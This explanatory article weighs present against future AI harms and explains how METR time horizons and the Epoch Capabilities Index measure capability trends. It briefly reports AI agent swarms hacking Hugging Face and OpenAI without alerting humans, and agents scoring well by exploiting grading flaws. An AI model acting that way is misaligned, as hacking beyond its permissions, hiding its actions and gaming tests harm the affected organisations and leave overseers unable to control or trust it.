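# How far extrapolating AI capability trends should shape priorities between present and future harms

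## What is the argument from capability trends to priorities?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved fast for about a decade, and many people now plan around that improvement. A capability trend is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do, as measured by a test or index. Extrapolating a trend means projecting it forward on the assumption that it keeps its shape. Governments, charities, companies and universities have limited money and staff to spend on the effects of AI. Some of the people who allocate these resources argue from the trends that later systems will be far more powerful, so effort should move from the failures of today's systems towards the dangers or benefits of later ones. Others think the trends are a poor guide to such decisions, or deny that present and future problems compete at all.

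### Curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers give it to one AI model after another, plot the scores against the models' release dates, and look at the shape of the curve.

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at C and takes time d to double (its doubling time), it reaches C × 2^(t/d) after time t. Modest differences in doubling time matter a good deal. Over 35 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every five months grows 128-fold. People usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend.

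A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the classic example of the total number of cases in an epidemic, which grows exponentially while there are plenty of people left to infect and levels off when there are few. The two curves look alike early on, which makes them hard for a forecaster to tell apart. The best-known capability trend measures the tasks AI systems can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. Suppose that this time is one hour today and doubles every six months. The table compares that exponential with a sigmoid that starts at the same point and grows at almost the same pace at first, but has a ceiling of 100 hours.

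| Years from now | Exponential (hours) | Sigmoid (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 64 | 39 |
| 4 | 256 | 72 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 |

The two forecasts differ by about 3% after one year, too little for most real measurements to show, but after five years one is eleven times the other.

### Present and future harms

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use are causing. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gathered several cases. After face-recognition software wrongly matched Porcha Woodruff to a suspect, police arrested her while she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. Amazon built, and later abandoned, a recruiting tool that learned to prefer men because it was trained on mostly male résumés. Content moderators in Kenya reported severe trauma from labeling violent material to train ChatGPT,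 and some took home as little as $1.32 an hour.

Future harms are the damage, including catastrophe, that people expect from AI systems more capable or more widely used than today's. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, describes several in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*: AI systems pursuing hostile goals of their own, terrorists using AI to kill on a scale they could not otherwise reach, and a dictator or company using it to seize power.

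Many harms are both present and future. Amodei also fears mass unemployment, and many copywriters and translators have already lost work to AI. Hostile or uncontrolled action by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) looked like a purely future harm until the summer of 2026. That summer, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. As the technology changes, future harms can become present ones, so a budget that divides money between the two goes out of date.

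### The four steps

Set out in full, the argument from trends to priorities runs like this:

1. A measured trend in AI capability will continue.
2. By some date, therefore, AI systems will be capable enough to make certain harms, or certain remedies, possible.
3. Work done now can affect how those harms or remedies turn out.
4. That work is worth more than the same effort spent on present harms.

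Amodei states the first half of the argument when he writes that, if capabilities keep improving exponentially, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years at most. He then lists the dangers a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses" appeared in a data centre around 2027.

Any of the four claims could be false even if the other three are true. The trend may change course, as in the table's right-hand column, and Amodei acknowledges that its continuation "is not certain".

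In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the trend but reject the conclusions usually drawn from it. They agree that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this leads to a loss of human control, because they think people and institutions can keep even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They also expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, since firms and professions adopt new technology slowly regardless of what laboratories produce.

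Even if the danger is real, early work on it may be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have made sense to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It notes that some bacteria now resist almost all antibiotics, and that many people wish doctors had prescribed the drugs more sparingly decades ago. The two analogies support different kinds of work. Doctors could have prescribed fewer antibiotics without forecasting which bacterium would become resistant or when, but a rule written for a machine that nobody can yet describe may not suit the machine once it exists.

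Extrapolating trends can't settle the last claim, because it is a comparison of worth. The answer depends heavily on how much someone cares about the far future. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and many of them name AI as this century's leading threat to humanity's existence. An argument that starts there gives enormous weight to even a small chance of catastrophe. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about whether such a catastrophe is likely weaken the case for putting distant AI harms before immediate ones, and also make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes. How much effort each side already receives matters too, because the choice is usually about the next researcher or grant. The AI Futures Project says that papers on bias, fairness and similar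 concerns at the major AI conferences outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment (AI acting disastrously against its makers' intentions) by at least ten to one. Even if that count is right, it shows where researchers work and is little evidence of how much harm one more paper on either subject would prevent.

Someone might give a 70% chance to the trend continuing, 70% to the harm becoming possible if it does, and 70% to present work making a difference in that case. Multiplying these leaves about a 34% chance that the work matters. At those odds, the argument still holds if the harm averted would be at least roughly three times as large as the present harm that the same money would relieve for certain, and people who fear extinction think it would be vastly larger than that. Narayanan and Kapoor object to multiplying such probabilities at all, because there is no class of similar past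 events and no precise model from which anyone could get the 70%.

### Two conclusions

People draw two different conclusions from the trend, and it is easy to confuse them. One is that work on future dangers should come first, which assumes that later systems will be more dangerous than today's. The other is that today's failures can be left alone because later models will fix them. This assumes that later systems will be better in exactly the respects where today's fail, and soon enough that the harm to people in the meantime does not change the conclusion.

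The premises are in slight tension, because if each new generation of models fixes the faults of the last without special effort, there is less reason to worry about later generations. Someone can hold both premises consistently only by distinguishing between kinds of failure. They might argue, for example, that as systems become more skilled, mistakes caused by a lack of skill will fade, while harms caused by a system's aims or its owner's use of it will grow. That distinction needs separate evidence, which rising benchmark scores do not provide.

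Rolling Stone India's profile of the researcher Joy Buolamwini describes an early case of waiting for a flaw in AI to be fixed. As a computer science student, she found that face-detection software often failed to register her dark-skinned face. She borrowed her fair-skinned roommate for tests and assumed that someone would fix the problem. A few years later, on another project, the software failed in the same way until she put on a white Halloween mask. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later measured the problem. The systems they tested misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against 0.8% for white men. Buolamwini had not extrapolated from a trend, and one case cannot establish what usually happens, but hers shows how a failure can last through years of general progress when nobody is working on part of its cause, here a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the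 training data.

### The exchange of 2023

The debate over priorities drew wide public attention in May 2023, and Gebru was a central figure in it. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until late 2020, when she lost the post in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The paper warned that these models pick up and amplify the prejudices in the text they learn from. Gebru says Google fired her, although the company says she resigned.

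Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. On 2 May, a CNN interviewer asked whether he now wished he had stood behind whistleblowers like Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his, and not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines outsmarting people and seizing control (transcribed in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*). Margaret Mitchell, who like Gebru had led Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade of influence at the company, especially after Gebru's removal.

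Hinton was alarmed because he had revised his forecast. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but now he said 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He changed his mind because of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and a growing suspicion that computers learn by a better method than brains do. Although he hadn't extrapolated from a trend, trend-based arguments rely on the same step, from expecting such machines sooner to considering them a more serious problem than bias.

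On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Hinton signed it. Two of the center's own research fellows, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then wrote in The Boston Globe that Hinton's way of talking should be avoided. They shared his worry about future systems, but argued that AI was already spreading disinformation, enabling mass surveillance and reinforcing discrimination in courts and hospitals, and that playing down these harms helped only the companies. They also traced both sets of problems to firms' incentives to build and release AI in ways that serve their own interests over everyone else's. If so, regulation that changes those incentives would help with both. It is less clear that knowing the common cause would help a funder decide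 how to divide a research budget between audits of face recognition and studies of how to control systems that do not exist yet.

That August, Rolling Stone India asked Hinton whether he stood by the remark. He said he still thought replacement by more intelligent machines was the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

### The main positions

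In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond calls people who plan by the trend "extrapolators". He compares the arrival of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami while most people on the beach carry on as before. Most have left the beach by now, he writes, but many still ignore the official forecasts and expect to ride out the wave from a high-rise. He calls the habit of repeatedly underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". The economist Tyler Cowen described a similar split over the new coronavirus in March 2020, in a column that the AI Futures Project quotes at length. "Growthers" looked at the rate of spread and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" knew that most of the world changes slowly most of the time, and distrusted any forecast that needed a growth rate to hold. Cowen leaned towards the growthers, who turned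 out to be right. But he also cited research in which base-rate thinking often beat expert judgement, so the coronavirus case alone is not enough to decide which habit to apply to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor represent the view that AI is a normal technology, in a sense of "normal" that includes even electricity and the internet. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They argue that if AI is normal, then inequality, job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. They also favour resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can foresee in detail.

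Their emphasis overlaps with the AI ethics community's, to which Gebru belongs, though the two groups start from different premises. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety researchers frame the problem as one of control, while AI ethics researchers frame it as one of justice. Many in the ethics community also argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. This objection holds only if attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms.

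*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is the fullest statement of the view that the choice between present and future harms is a false one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who also wrote the Globe reply, propose that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Work on biased algorithms and work on AI-assisted terrorism would then belong to one field, and funders would judge every project on its merits instead of considering catastrophic or futuristic risks separately. This would remove a boundary that has excluded some researchers when governments ask for advice. Funders would still need forecasts, because the merits of a project against a future harm depend on how likely that harm is and how soon it could come.

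## How are AI capability trends measured, and what do they show?

To estimate how soon a future harm could arrive, a forecaster needs a measure of how fast AI systems are improving. Within a few years, and sometimes within months, the best models get nearly everything right on a given benchmark, so its scores can no longer show further improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, avoids this problem by converting test results into human working time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Many claims that AI capability is growing exponentially are based on one of these two measures.

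### Timing people and machines

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score all of them.

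To find out how long each task takes a person, the researchers recruited skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. They estimated the times themselves for 21 tasks that had no human timings. The professionals saw the same instructions as the AI systems and did not know the projects beforehand. A two-hour task in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is therefore one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

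AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Each runs as an agent, with software that lets it use tools such as a command line, and tries each task several times (about eight in the original study). Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. Agents sometimes score well by exploiting a flaw in the grading, so METR also searches for such runs and has people review them.

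### From successes to hours

AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline for each system with a curve:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds drop by b each time the task doubles in length, and a sets their overall level. A statistical program picks the a and b that best match the system's record of successes and failures. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of success, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is 2^(a/b).

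Suppose that for some system, with t in minutes, a is 3.6 and b is 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | −2.4 | 8% |

This system has a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 13 minutes. A gap of this size is normal. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

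A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. People often misread it as how long the AI works, but AI agents usually finish several times faster. A 50% horizon describes the success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR examined GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

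METR fits each system's curve using only that system's results, not its release date, so the horizons could have risen by equal steps from year to year, levelled off or fallen. Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They therefore observed the exponential trend rather than assuming it in the fit. A doubling time does presuppose an exponential, since it comes from the slope of that line, but they also tested alternatives. Linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both matched the data much less well.

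METR has not adopted a sigmoid because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It adds that when a sigmoid is fitted only to the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data change the estimated ceiling enormously. This makes any particular estimate of the ceiling unreliable, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

The shape of the trend depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, so some tenfold increases in the time horizon are much easier to achieve than others.

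### From seven months to four

In the original study, the time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the doubling time was only about 70 days, although that estimate covers models from little more than a year.

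The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. If the tasks are too easy or too hard for AI systems, all the horizons shift together and the slope of the trend stays about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It allowed for the uncertainty in METR's human timings, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should.

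In January 2026 METR revised the measure and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 models. METR's figures show that the doubling time depends heavily on the trend line's start date. The last column gives the growth over a year that each new doubling time implies.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
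|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 row still uses the original estimates for the oldest models because METR did not rerun them. The figure for the original tasks is 196 days here, not 207, because METR had added the 2025 models by then.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. But the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up, because the doubling time on the original suite also gets shorter with later starting dates. The shortest doubling time, 89 days, comes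 from the shortest period, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. For the period since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the rate since 2019 and nearly 300-fold at the rate since 2024, so planning from the trend requires knowing which years it covers.

### Running out of long tasks

These are some of the 50% horizons on the newer suite, with 95% confidence intervals. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the rest come from METR's release.

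| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

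The estimated horizon more than doubled in the two and a half months between the last two models, but the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 could not do. METR needs failures to estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, so the upper part of the curve is guesswork if the system succeeds on nearly everything. The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks, as METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and estimated the others. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

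In May 2026 METR published a 50% time horizon of roughly 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The problem was less acute at higher success rates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours, well inside the range of the suite. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the same point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replying to those who said that Mythos had broken the chart. He argued that METR had run out of tasks only for people content with 50% success. He is right that the suite could still tell models apart at 80%, but METR expects horizons at different success rates to follow similar trends, so using a higher success rate would only have delayed the need for longer tasks.

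METR published a successor on 20 November 2026, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models do worse where success takes judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. Doubling times are much easier to find for tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work that requires judgement to remain hard to establish.

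METR's original study found a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America also says that the original plot showed one every four months. Four months is about right for models since 2023 on the revised suite, and reports of METR's work often confuse the two figures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly about software, while the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on a much wider range of tests, including mathematics, science and image understanding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the index's method, which is meant to overcome the problem that old and new models have hardly any informative tests in common. GPT-2 and some far better models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores would not show which is better. Recent models would all do about equally well on WinoGrande,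 an old test of common-sense reasoning.

Their solution is a form of item-response theory, which statisticians use to compare people who have answered different exam questions. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the Cs, Ds and slopes together until the formula comes as close as possible to the scores that models really obtained. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of those scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test. If an old model and a middling one share an easy benchmark, and the middling one shares a harder benchmark with a new model, the fit can place all three on one scale. To make sure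 of enough overlap, they dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

Ho and colleagues' study assigns the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and gives the original GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The study's formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 93%, which makes them look fairly similar. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, it predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The gap in capability on the index is the same whichever of the two benchmarks is used.

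Only differences between C and D affect the formula, so adding ten to every C and D would leave the fit unchanged. Because the scale has no true zero, it makes no sense to say that one model is twice as capable as another or that capability doubles. The index can show whether yearly gains are getting larger. As with the time horizon, the fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, but the best models' scores still rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

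Epoch AI publishes the index on an easier-to-read scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, 0.55 units a year is between 13 and 16 points a year, depending on which of two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is assigned the score of 130.

Linear growth on the index and exponential growth in time horizons can describe the same progress. Among models with both measures, Ho and colleagues found that the index score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Each gain of 0.55 units goes with a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, which amounts to a doubling roughly every four months. Naam gives a similar rule of thumb of about five points on the published index for each doubling of the 80% horizon. Because the two measures work so differently, their agreement makes it less likely that the trend is an accident of METR's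 choice of tasks. They aren't completely independent, however, since many of the index's benchmarks also test coding and mathematics. The measures can also disagree about a single model. Marcus points out that Mythos, which went beyond the end of METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The index therefore tracks a broad average, and forecasting one particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, requires a test of that skill.

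### Has progress sped up?

It is hard to tell by eye whether a noisy trend has started rising faster, and a more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test, comparing how well different curves predict results that were not used to fit them.

The researchers used four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a coding test. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so acceleration in that metric means the time horizon itself grew faster than exponentially.

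They fitted eight candidate curves to each metric. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a single line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards with varying steepness, the hyperbola most steeply.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data alone and measured how far its predictions missed the later results. It then added one more data point, fitted the curve again, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways, one of them meant to keep more frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress, and removed observations to see whether the most accurate curve changed. Its main conclusions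 held in all these checks.

Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics. The best predictions came from a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Forecasters who agree that progress accelerated can still disagree about what comes next, because progress is steady after a jump to a steeper line but keeps getting faster on a hyperbola. The test also does not isolate a cause. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and over the same few months developers began to use more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results.

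The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent training on such conditions. The lack of acceleration may also be weak evidence, because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

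If the suggestion about training is right, it also matters for the other three results, which come mostly from programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these areas, and computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relies on well-specified tests for the most striking recent finding, that Anthropic's models are now improving faster than before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) puts the new pace at very roughly twice the earlier one.

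## What does a higher score mean outside the test?

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what people take it to measure. A driving test is meant to measure whether people can drive safely, so it has little construct validity if they pass by memorising the route. METR's time horizon measures success on a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, but people often treat it as a measure of how much skilled work AI could take over or how dangerous AI has become.

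Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, list what must be true for a measure like this to be valid. The tasks must resemble the work people care about. One number for each AI system and one for each task must be enough to predict which systems succeed at which tasks. Human working time must mean the same thing from task to task, and longer tasks must be harder for AI. The same increase in the horizon must also represent the same gain in ability at every point on the scale.

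### Equal distances, unequal gains

METR's fitting formula is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a given AI system by a fixed amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption. They used the records of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, without fixing in advance the shape of the curve relating difficulty to human time. Longer tasks were harder overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a smaller gain than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on METR's chart. They also repeatedly hid about a fifth of the groups of similar tasks and predicted the missing results. Their curve was more accurate than the straight line implied by METR's assumption on all 12 measures they used.

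The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon and stretched the scale to fit, the points fell almost exactly on METR's. So METR's chart may track ability on these tasks well even where it gives the wrong number of minutes. The agreement may not hold for longer tasks, because the suite they studied stops at about 30 hours. Beyond that point, difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply, and anyone who extrapolates to horizons of months has to assume one or the other.

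Capability has no natural unit like the metre, and better statistics cannot supply one. A test score usually shows only which of two systems is better, and the size of the gap depends on the choice of scale. If an hour of time horizon were a unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe of an update that came less than three months later. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about one doubling, compared with roughly 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

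The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty, since a problem a little beyond someone's training can take them many times as long as one a little within it. If so, AI systems whose skill improved steadily would still show exponential growth when measured in hours of human work. Hours may be the right unit for an employer, who pays by the hour, but whether AI "is improving exponentially" depends partly on the unit. A planner can get a more reliable answer by asking about a particular ability, such as whether AI systems can break into a hospital's network without human help, because that answer is the same on any scale.

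### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% success rate only on tasks lasting 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the rest of METR's curve, because the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in length.

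A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of 1.39. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes takes 3.4 halvings, so b, the increase in log-odds per halving, is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.4. A 99% chance has log-odds of 4.6, which takes 11.3 halvings from 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Chance of success | Log-odds | Halvings from 4 h 49 min | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 4 h 49 min |
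| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 | 7 minutes |
| 98% | 3.89 | 9.6 | 22 seconds |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 | 7 seconds |

Only the first two lengths come from METR. The others show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, but the seven seconds is not a measurement. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite now contains. It would also require that fewer than 1% of those tasks be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

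METR's formula is also least accurate at the top of the curve. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the entire curve. In a study of its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The first scores for Opus 4.5 also predate March 2026, when METR corrected an error that had made all its curves slightly too flat. Both problems would tend to make the seven-second figure too low.

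Even the 80% figures are in dispute. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried would raise them, some by up to a factor of two. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the figures are about ten times too high because METR does not model how much tasks vary in difficulty.

METR expects horizons at every success rate to grow at a similar pace. If they do, and they double every four months, the rough curve above implies that a model that completes five-hour tasks 99% of the time would arrive almost four years after one that completes them half the time. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. A forecast based on the 50% horizon could be years early for those tasks.

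### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. METR often had to estimate how long the tasks take humans, so these figures are rougher than those for its own tasks.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
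| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | about as fast |
| Self-driving | not comparable | doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful figure | no meaningful figure |

The researchers found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, which supports planning by the trend. But ability differed greatly between fields. Computer use was about two years behind programming, and the makers of one computer-use benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A single weak skill can hold back a system that has most of the other skills it needs. In January 2026 METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

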